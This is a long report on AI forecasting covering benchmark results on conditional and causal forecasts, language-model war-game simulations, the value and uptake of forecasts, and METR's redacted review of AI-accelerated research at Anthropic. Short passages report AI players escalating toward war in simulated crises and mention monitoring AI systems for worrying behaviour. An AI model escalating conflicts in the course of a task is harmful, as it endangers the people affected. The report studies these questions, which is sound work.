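Good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested this about a year earlier and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. They seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. They would not guess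 whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person.

The institute does not appear to have published that test. Its closest published result comes from the original ForecastBench study, in which Karger and colleagues paired questions and asked models for the probability of every combination of answers. Conditional probabilities can be calculated from these forecasts. In the safety-rule example, the chance of both a rule and an incident is 12.5% and the chance of a rule is 50%, so the chance of an incident given the rule is 12.5 ÷ 50, or 25%.

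On single questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the best model 0.122. With the paired questions included, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130, so the gap roughly doubled. The superforecasters had not answered the paired questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their forecasts for the two events as if the events were unrelated. This probably understates how well people would have done.

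These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current systems. The institute is preparing a new benchmark for conditional questions and expects results within a few months.

### Replaying a simulated world

In the real world, nobody sees what would have happened under the option not taken, so nobody can directly score a forecast of it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. Computer-controlled civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and let it continue from there.

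Forecasters receive a report on a game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of text and tables and a set of maps. They answer questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether the Komi civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The main set has 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, from 11 games. For the causal questions, the researchers either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They told the forecasters about the change and scored the forecasts against what happened in the altered game.

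Even the ordinary questions were difficult. On yes/no questions, the nine models in the main comparison had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Their average score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. The models could read the reports, since they answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly.

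When told about a change, all nine models made forecasts that were closer on average to what happened in the altered games than their original forecasts were. The average gain ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. But a model can show a gain and still misjudge the effect. If a change cut the chance of a war from 40% to 20%, a model that moved its forecast from 40% to 35% would show a gain while missing three-quarters of the effect.

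Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, did much worse. Adding an empty condition to its questions barely changed its Brier score (0.165 with the condition, 0.169 without). When the condition was the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues use this result to show that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is far worse than the score from answering 50% every time. Either the model misjudged what the switch would do, or the altered games were much harder to predict.

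The benchmark scores each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so random events may cause some of the difference between an original game and its altered version. Lee and colleagues suggest playing each version many times, which would show how much a change affects the probability of an outcome.

The researchers have also not yet released the part of the benchmark that would test conditional forecasts. It would use a large collection of unaltered games, in which some civilisations became republics on their own. Such civilisations have already discovered the necessary technology, so they may already be stronger than others. Comparing forecasts about them with forecasts about those the researchers switched to republics would show whether models mistake a sign of strength for a cause.

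There is also no useful human score yet. Ten people answered 24 questions about quantities, and their combined forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have got by spreading the probability evenly over all the answers.

### From Freeciv to real decisions

Alexander argues that the game can still provide preliminary evidence. Forecasting the real world is harder, but the difference in difficulty between ordinary and causal questions may be similar in the game and the real world. Models that did well on the game's ordinary yes/no questions also tended to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions (a correlation of 0.43), which is some evidence that the game measures a general skill. No one has shown a similar correlation for causal questions.

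Freeciv's rules are fixed, and its civilisations follow simple programs. An AI company facing a new safety rule can lobby against it, move abroad or comply only on paper, and much of the rule's effect depends on which it does. Success in Freeciv would therefore be weak evidence that a model could advise a regulator. Failure would be stronger evidence that it couldn't, because a model that misjudges causes in a simple world will probably misjudge them in a complicated one.

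Merrill and colleagues found inverse scaling in the games, and a related analysis found another weakness. At the most distant dates, civilisations' treasuries fell below the forecast 10th percentile about half the time, instead of a tenth of the time. A decision-maker who relied on such forecasts would badly underestimate the risk of a collapse.

Testing forecasts of a real decision's effects requires estimating what would have happened without it. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a test based on five policy changes affecting crowdsourced fact-checking on social media. A statistical model uses data from before each change to estimate how much activity there would have been without it. Language models and 12 people then forecast whether actual activity would be more than 20% above that estimate, more than 20% below it, or in between. The test has 40 questions, covering four measures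 of activity over two periods for each change.

The correct answers in this test are only as accurate as the statistical model used to produce them. Its estimate of a policy's effect might include the effect of a news story from the same week. The 40 questions also come from only five policies, so a forecaster who misjudges one policy may get eight answers wrong.

### How automated scenario planning would work

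Many decisions depend on how several parties respond to one another, which is difficult to express in a single question. Forethought proposes software that would simulate these responses. For the safety rule, it would work like this:

1. The user describes the situation and the proposed rule. The software asks about missing details, such as the size of the fines, or tries several versions.
2. The software identifies the main actors, such as the ministry, AI laboratories and foreign governments, and researches them.
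3. Language models play the actors and choose what each does next.
4. Another model, the game master, decides what happens as a result, and the story moves forward in time.
5. The software runs the story hundreds of times.
6. It reports how often each outcome occurred and where the stories diverged, and the user can ask what would happen if something were different.

To estimate the effect of the rule, the user would run the simulation with and without it. Because the user decides whether the rule exists, its existence is not evidence about the speed of progress. Freeciv has the same advantage, but it uses a fixed program to calculate the consequences of each move, whereas here a language model has to judge them.

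More runs cannot correct the game master's mistakes. If an incident occurs in 20% of 400 runs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, but that covers only chance differences between runs. If the game master underestimates how often laboratories evade rules, another 400 runs will repeat the error.

Parts of such a system already exist. Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, has built a war game in which either a person or a language model can play any side. The laboratory expects the technology to cut the time needed to plan and run a war game from months to as little as a few days.

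### Do simulated players behave like people?

A simulation can predict the results of a decision only if its actors respond roughly as real ones would. War games can partly test this, because people and models can play the same roles. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game. Players chose from 21 actions, including diplomacy, cyberattacks and opening fire.

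GPT-3.5 and the experts showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the stronger models resembled the experts less. The simulated players hardly disagreed in their discussions, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did, so a scenario tool built on those models could not have shown how a change of leader might alter a country's response.

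Newer models also chose differently from people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of American MBA students in four simulated crises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of decisions. Three of the crises had a second round, where agreement fell to between 16 and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match about 17 to 33% of the time.

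Low agreement with the students does not prove that the models were unrealistic, because the students were not experienced officials and another group of students might have chosen differently. The pattern of disagreement is more informative. The models were closest to the students when responding to a wildfire and furthest from them in a dispute over the Arctic. They mostly justified their actions in terms of cooperation and stability, yet all six chose more severe actions in the second round. They reasoned little about how to defeat an opponent, and a planner needs that kind of reasoning to predict how a hostile government would react.

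In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. They argue that nobody knows why AI players escalate. If the cause is the wording of the instructions or how developers trained the model, the share of runs that end in war reveals little about real countries. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that nuclear games between language models offer little insight into conflicts that people control.

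In other games, people play against a model. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game from November 2025 in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI adversary in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The organisers wanted to know whether an off-the-shelf system could credibly imitate a state. An adversary that convinces experienced players is useful for training and for exposing weak plans, but it could still be poor at predicting what the real state would do.

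### Why a coherent story is hard to check

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only a 26% chance. But in a set of several hundred scenarios, one will probably resemble whatever happens, so a match proves little about the method that produced them.

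Forethought suggests running the simulation software on past crises, checking whether its results contradict each other, and comparing them with expert opinion. It concedes that none of these checks would fully show whether a simulation captures how events unfold. A model's training data may include how a past crisis ended, results can agree with each other and still be wrong, and experts may share the model's assumptions.

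Users could get better evidence by turning the runs into forecasts. If a new safety rule leads a laboratory to delay a model within three months in 30% of the runs, the software has in effect given that event a 30% chance. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone could check the software's calibration. Forethought hopes that a good record on the checkable parts of scenarios would justify some trust in the rest. But this record would cover only the decisions people actually made, and the effect of a decision also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

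A large funder could test causal forecasts directly by choosing at random among applications it considers equally good, then comparing the forecast effect of funding with the actual difference in outcomes between funded and unfunded projects. If funding raised the success rate from 40% to 50%, the funder would need about 385 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few funders have that many evenly matched applications, and a government adopting a single national safety rule has no comparison group.

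## What happens when forecasts reach decision-makers?

A forecast helps a decision-maker only if it arrives in time and could change what they do. Governments have run accurate forecasting programmes and then let them lapse, and there is little evidence on whether better forecasts lead to better decisions. Forecasts of AI capabilities face a further obstacle because much of the best evidence is private. Even so, in November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of its own safety thresholds because of the progress it expected from future models.

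### How much is a forecast worth?

Suppose a ministry can spend £10 million on a safeguard that would prevent a £50 million loss from a new AI capability, and the capability has a 30% chance of arriving. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 0.3 × £50 million, or £15 million. The safeguard costs less than that, so the ministry should prepare. A forecast is worth the amount by which it lowers this £10 million cost on average.

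Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster can sort such threats into some with a 60% chance and others with a 10% chance. For the average to be 30%, the first group must contain 40% of the threats. The ministry prepares for those and takes its chances with the rest, so its average cost in millions is

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.1 × 50) = 7

The forecaster saves £3 million per decision, and the ministry should be willing to pay up to that much for the forecast. A perfect forecaster would save £7 million, because the ministry would buy the safeguard only in the 30% of cases that needed it. The table compares these with some other well-calibrated forecasters:

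| Probabilities the forecaster gives | When the ministry prepares | Average saving | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | Always | 0 | 0.21 |
| 25% or 33% | Always | 0 | 0.21 |
| 21% or 90% | Always | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10% or 60% | At 60% | £3 million | 0.15 |
| 0% or 100% | At 100% | £7 million | 0 |

The safeguard is worth buying whenever the probability is above 20%. A forecaster whose forecasts never fall below 20% does not change the decision, even if they are almost as accurate as the forecaster who saves £3 million.

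Which forecaster is most useful also depends on the decision. If the safeguard cost £25 million, it would be worth buying only if the probability were above 50%, so at 30% the ministry would not buy it. The forecaster who says 21% or 90% would then save about £2.6 million, and the one who says 10% or 60% would save only £2 million, despite having the better Brier score.

Timing matters as much as accuracy. If the safeguard takes nine months to build, the ministry has to decide nine months ahead, and a later forecast cannot affect the decision. Forecasters usually become more accurate as an event approaches, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and timeliness. A perfect forecast that arrived in time in only one case out of three would save £2.3 million on average, less than the rougher forecast that always arrived in time.

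### Finding questions that could change a decision

Forecasting platforms have seldom chosen their questions to inform a particular decision. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, looks at the first questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. One asked how many papers on language processing would appear on a research website between 2021 and 2030. Another asked how much software and information services would contribute to the American economy at the end of 2030. The answers might improve general understanding, but they would change few people's actions.

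The essay contrasts this with someone deciding whether to start a company. That person can look up how often start-ups succeed, adjust for their own circumstances and compare the likely income with a salary. Similar questions about AI could include whether a particular line of safety research will succeed or whether a funder will renew a grant. The essay concedes that these may be worse forecasting questions because they are harder to resolve clearly.

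Researchers have tried to find better questions by interviewing experts. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which earlier events with at least a 10% chance of happening would greatly change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 questions with dates and resolution rules.

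Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The study used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", based on how much the forecaster expected to change their mind. The likelihood of the event matters as well as its importance. Suppose someone puts a risk at 5%:

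- An event with a 0.1% chance would raise the estimate to 50%. The forecaster expects to move by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, because the event will almost certainly not happen.
- An event with a 40% chance would raise the estimate to 8%, and its absence would lower it to 3%. The expected movement is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 points.

The second question is therefore far more informative, although its answer could never be as dramatic.

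McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

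The interviews also focused more on concrete harms from AI, which made up 20% of the experts' questions but only 7% of those on the platforms. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems would cause a harm such as keeping at least 5% of a country's voters out of a national election. The most informative popular question scored less than a tenth as much. Even the best question from the interviews reached only 6.3% of the maximum possible score, so no single event would settle the argument about extinction.

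The nine-fold difference is weaker evidence than it appears. Platform users had not chosen their questions for what they would reveal about extinction, so those questions were easy to outperform. With only eight forecasters, one or two unusual people could have changed the averages. The forecasters were also predicting how their own views would change, and nobody can check those predictions until the outcomes are known.

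The measure also counts changes of belief that would not change any decision. Moving from 25% to 33% counts as informative but does not help the ministry. An organisation could adapt the method by asking its staff which events would make them change a budget or a rule, then asking how likely those events are.

Another limitation is the time and work involved. The study took more than 20 interviews and ran from May 2022 to October 2023. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to write or filter the questions, and FutureSearch tried something similar in 2026.

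### Does help from a language model improve decisions?

The best-known trial of human forecasters with AI help is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), the experiment with 991 people in which assistants made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Participants answered six questions and could consult an assistant as they worked. Some had an assistant told to reason like a superforecaster, while others had one told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

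Both of the stronger assistants helped, including the one designed to give bad advice. Talking a question through with a knowledgeable model may be useful even when its forecasts are poor. But the trial had only six questions, so a single one could make a large difference. When the researchers left out one question with extreme answers, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The models in the trial are also long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a current system would help.

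Participants made forecasts but no decisions, and an improvement of this size might not change what someone does. Cutting the ministry's Brier score of 0.21 by a quarter would bring it to about 0.16, the same score as the forecaster in the table who gives probabilities of 21% or 90% and saves nothing.

A trial would give AI forecasts to some officials but not others, and compare the costs of their decisions. With the forecaster who says 10% or 60%, the ministry pays £10 million in 40% of cases, loses £50 million in 6% and pays nothing in the other 54%. Because these costs vary so much, researchers would need about 120 such decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the £3 million saving. Most ministries don't make that many comparable decisions in a decade, so they could not tell from their own results whether a forecaster was helping.

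### What happened when governments tried forecasting

Governments have published little about their own use of AI forecasters, so their experience with human forecasters is the best available guide. From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for staff with security clearance. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that the market was more accurate than the probabilities readers inferred from the agencies' written analysis. The market closed anyway, and the Lawfare article blamed bureaucratic politics and inertia for the end of this and other American experiments.

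The British government launched an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Within a year about 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied governments had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. These figures show that officials will take part in forecasting, but not whether ministers used the results.

Another American programme tried to tie its forecasts more closely to policy. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* describes Foretell, a pilot project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. CSET wrote three scenarios for the AI industry and US-China relations. In the first, the two countries kept a tense balance. In the second, tensions eased as a global AI industry grew. In the third, globalisation broke down and AI became more national.

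Nobody can forecast a whole scenario reliably, so CSET looked for measurable signs that would distinguish one scenario from another, such as trade between the two countries and the size of Defense Department grants for AI research. Foretell's 1,000 members then forecast those figures. The early forecasts favoured the two outcomes with rising tension and more military investment in AI.

This is a practical way to connect forecasts with the broad questions policymakers ask, but the early forecasts left two outcomes plausible. To affect policy, the exercise would also have needed an official whose decision depended on which of the two was more likely. Foretell later became INFER, which the research organisation RAND took over and now runs as the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

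### Why good forecasts go unused

Forecasts reach officials separately from the analysis they read. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* says that modern forecasting research began as an attempt to improve American intelligence reports, which fed directly into decisions. Forecasting platforms now mostly publish probabilities without analysis. The essay says it has often been more useful for forecasters to study a subject in depth and write a report that includes predictions. Few do so, partly because platforms pay badly and reward people for answering many questions quickly. AI forecasters remove much of that constraint because they can research a subject quickly.

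Officials also have personal reasons to avoid relying on forecasts. Without a forecaster, the ministry in the example always buys the safeguard, so it is never unprepared for the threat. With the forecaster who says 10% or 60%, it saves £3 million on average but suffers the full loss in 6% of cases. After one of those losses, the responsible official would have to explain not buying the safeguard, and "the forecast was only 10%" would sound like an excuse. Nobody would notice the savings, which would be spread over many budgets. These incentives make it harder to find the internal backer that Forethought considers essential.

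A published record of accuracy would help a forecaster win trust, but records can mislead. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of occurring each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says almost zero. There is a 67% chance that nothing happens in 20 years, in which case the second forecaster will have the better score. An organisation that chose advisers by score would then pick the second forecaster, who gave no warning of the risk.

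A warning can make a forecaster's record look worse if it leads people to prevent the disaster. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 60% chance and the government prevents it, the forecast looks too high. The forecaster could instead state the probability if the government does nothing, but then nobody can score the forecast if the government acts. An organisation can partly avoid this problem by recording what it did in response to each warning, so that it doesn't count a prevented disaster as a false alarm.

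### When the best evidence is private

A government that trusts forecasts still needs evidence to base them on, and AI companies hold much of that evidence. METR's assessment of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows how much private evidence can matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the evidence METR saw, which included measurements from training, test scores of unreleased models, forecasts of a future model's results, and interviews with staff.

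METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace. Including the internal models made the acceleration much clearer. An AI forecaster that searches public pages would also have lacked those internal results.

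Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not public, and let METR tell readers when this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement where the evidence was hardest to judge.

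They can try to fill the gap by reasoning from what is public. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. The steps are:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power grows as before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
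2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, improving methods *k* times as fast requires *k*² times as much work, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate. But neither figure is strong evidence for the other, because Cotra's depends on a very simple model and METR has warned about self-reports of this kind. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and wording. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys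 accurately. The risk report, too, relied substantially on private evidence, according to METR's updated review.

A company's public report can also differ from what it tells an evaluator. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

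The public statement was accurate if 1.97 was right, but it left out how close the figure was to 2. A reader could reasonably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator that needed nine months to write a rule would have wanted to know that in July. METR did not publish its view until 5 November, almost four months later.

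Companies choose to publish some internal data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. That figure is a poor substitute for the missing evidence, because more code does not necessarily mean better models. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was to keep the evidence from its competitors. Officials could use the full report without giving competitors that evidence, but they would have to keep it secret.

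### A forecast that triggered a commitment

An organisation can decide in advance what it will do if a forecast passes a certain level, so that it doesn't lose time arguing about the response when the warning comes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a commitment of this kind.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the policy's threshold for automated research, which Anthropic can meet in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did before. AI, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead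 to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's view changed quickly over three versions of a financial filing:

- On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November it added that it had missed one in this way before, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

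The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Because the policy's threshold uses the word "expect", the company can act on a forecast before test scores show faster progress. The scores show it only after the research behind it is finished, so waiting for a clear trend would make the company act late. However, relying on forecasts will sometimes lead the company to act on progress that never comes.

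How early such a threshold takes effect depends on how likely something must be to count as expected, which the passages Zinner quotes do not specify. In the ministry's case, the safeguard is worth buying at any probability above 20%. A rule that applied only when the capability was more likely than not would miss every case between 20% and 50%. The same issue arises with Anthropic's July models. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then, but METR considered it plausible that it had. If METR meant a probability of 40%, a rule set at 20% would have applied in July, and one set at 50% would not.

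Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models' aims are acceptable, and risk reports with outside review. In the same policy, Anthropic separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

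The forecast clearly led to a declaration, but it is too early to say whether it has led to different actions. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision. Some of the planned measures might also have gone ahead without the forecast.

Outsiders also can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Forecasts of future models' results were among the evidence it kept METR from publishing. The company makes the forecast, decides whether the forecast meets the threshold, and can rewrite the policy. Three new versions of the policy took effect between late April and early July 2026. Anthropic could make its judgement easier to assess by giving METR dated forecasts, which METR could publish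 once they were no longer commercially sensitive. Anyone could then score the forecasts and use that record to assess Anthropic's later declarations.

### Public forecasts or private tools?

A government, company or laboratory could buy its own AI forecaster or use public forecasts. The economic case for publishing is that one forecast can serve many users at no extra cost. Suppose 50 organisations face the ministry's decision, and a forecast that would save each of them £3 million costs £5 million to produce. None would buy it alone, although together they would save £150 million. A government or charity could pay for it and publish the result.

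The organisations could draw different conclusions from the same forecast. If it were 30%, an organisation whose safeguard cost £10 million should buy it, but one whose safeguard cost £25 million should not. A published probability is therefore more useful than a published recommendation.

Public forecasts can also reach people who would not have asked for them. A laboratory head who has staked their reputation on one strategy has little reason to commission a forecast of its failure. If such a forecast is already public, employees, journalists and regulators can ask about it. A published forecast needs evidence that a hostile reader could check, since someone with a lot to lose is unlikely to change course because of a number alone. Forethought adds that when many people have similar analyses, it is harder to mislead them or to profit from knowing more than they do.

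Private tools can use an organisation's confidential data and answer questions that matter to nobody else. A finance ministry planning a sensitive tax change, for example, could not put its questions on a public platform without revealing the plan. Most published forecasts don't cover any particular user's options, but an organisation can enter its own options and costs into a private tool, which makes it easier to forecast what would follow from each one.

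Forethought favours broad distribution because private tools could widen inequalities. If spending more on computing power keeps improving forecasts, the richest users will have the best ones and could use them to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others. Forethought still expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, because the tools may be expensive and take time to use well. The public would benefit indirectly, for example through news articles or through forecasts built into search engines.

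Publishing forecasts would help most on questions where public evidence is good and many organisations face similar choices, such as when AI systems will be able to find a certain kind of software flaw. Laboratories would still know more than outsiders about their own unreleased models. For questions that depend on those models, outsiders need access to the evidence itself, either directly or through an evaluator such as METR.

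## What could go wrong when decisions rest on machine forecasts?

Experiments show that people follow wrong advice from AI systems, that different AI forecasters make similar errors, and that a single fake news article can reverse an AI forecast. Outside the laboratory, people have interfered with the sources that settle bets on future events. Some other dangers are still hypothetical. Forecasts could speed up an AI race, and rich users could outmanoeuvre everyone else.

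### Following wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline to answer questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose these questions because their AI system almost always got them wrong.

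In one experiment, people who could consult an AI declined to answer only 3% of the questions, while people without it declined 44%. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones helped only partly, as those with the AI got 17% right and those without it got 33%.

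"I don't know" is often a reasonable answer to a question about the next generation of AI systems, but an AI forecaster will usually give a number anyway. The film trivia study may not apply to forecasting, since it tested a different task and the researchers deliberately used questions the AI would get wrong. Following a forecaster that is usually right makes sense, provided that users can tell when it has stopped being right.

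Feedback helps people tell a reliable AI adviser from an unreliable one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed science, logic and probability questions with an AI adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed it 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong.

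Strategic forecasts are slow to check. An official who asks what AI systems will be able to do in two years must wait two years to learn whether the forecast was right. One miss also proves little. An evaluator would need about 85 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of noticing that events a forecaster rates at 10% really happen 20% of the time. An organisation can collect results faster by asking many short-term questions on the same subject, which takes little effort with an AI forecaster, but a good record over three months may not carry over to two years.

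Officials can also write down their own estimate before they see the machine's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people do this in a forecasting game about running a city. After seeing recommendations from two AI systems, people still gave their first estimate about a third of the weight.

Giving weight to their own first guess protects officials from a bad forecaster but makes a good one less useful. The ministry from the previous section should buy its £10 million safeguard whenever the chance of a £50 million loss is above 20%. Suppose two AI forecasters both estimate the chance at 10%, and the official's first guess was 45%. If the official gives that guess a third of the weight, the combined estimate is about 22%, and the ministry buys the safeguard. If the AI forecasts were right, it has spent £10 million to avoid an expected loss of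 £5 million.

People may also trust forecasts selectively. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the public will accept a figure such as 11% from a machine, although many people dismiss the same figure as falsely precise when it comes from a person. But when two AI forecasters put the chance of a verified US–China treaty to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%, the blogger decided that the question was probably outside the forecasters' expertise. The blogger's own movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. The blogger may be right, but an official could say the same about any unwelcome forecast.

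### When forecasters share their mistakes

Consulting several forecasters protects a decision-maker only if the forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair. Averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this number of independent forecasters:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If ten agencies use different AI forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.8, their combined forecasts are equivalent to only 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent forecasts. Adding more agencies barely helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Forecasts from ten people whose errors correlate at 0.2 would be equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones.

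In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without search, about 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Earlier research cited by Spiro puts the correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

The 0.77 correlation overstates how far the models share mistakes, because Spiro measured error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which includes luck nobody could have foreseen. If two perfect forecasters both gave a 50% chance of heads on a series of coin tosses, their errors would correlate perfectly, although neither had made a mistake. The human figures may also come from different kinds of questions. But all three models did share a clear bias toward "yes", giving it too high a probability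 by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts can't remove a bias they all have.

Newer models with access to research still make similar forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) examines the forecasting company Mantic's best combination of five forecasts. On 113 questions, replacing Grok 4 with the best alternative worsened the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1 points, because other models made nearly the same forecasts. The models worked from research gathered in advance, which may have made their forecasts more alike than if each model had done its own searches.

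Agreement between AI forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share the same errors. Astral Codex Ten asked two of them how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and found it encouraging that their answers, 7% and 8.8%, were so close. A human superforecaster's estimate of 5–10% probably supported the forecasts better, since a person is less likely to make the same errors as the AIs.

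People who consult the same AI may also start making the same mistakes. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, the deliberately overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate, but it raised the error of the group's median forecast from 0.15 to 0.28 when one question with extreme answers was excluded. One likely reason is that people who would have erred in different directions now erred in the same one. With that question included, the assistant improved the median too, so the evidence is mixed.

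Spiro looked for the same effect on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but their shared movement towards the truth explained this. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

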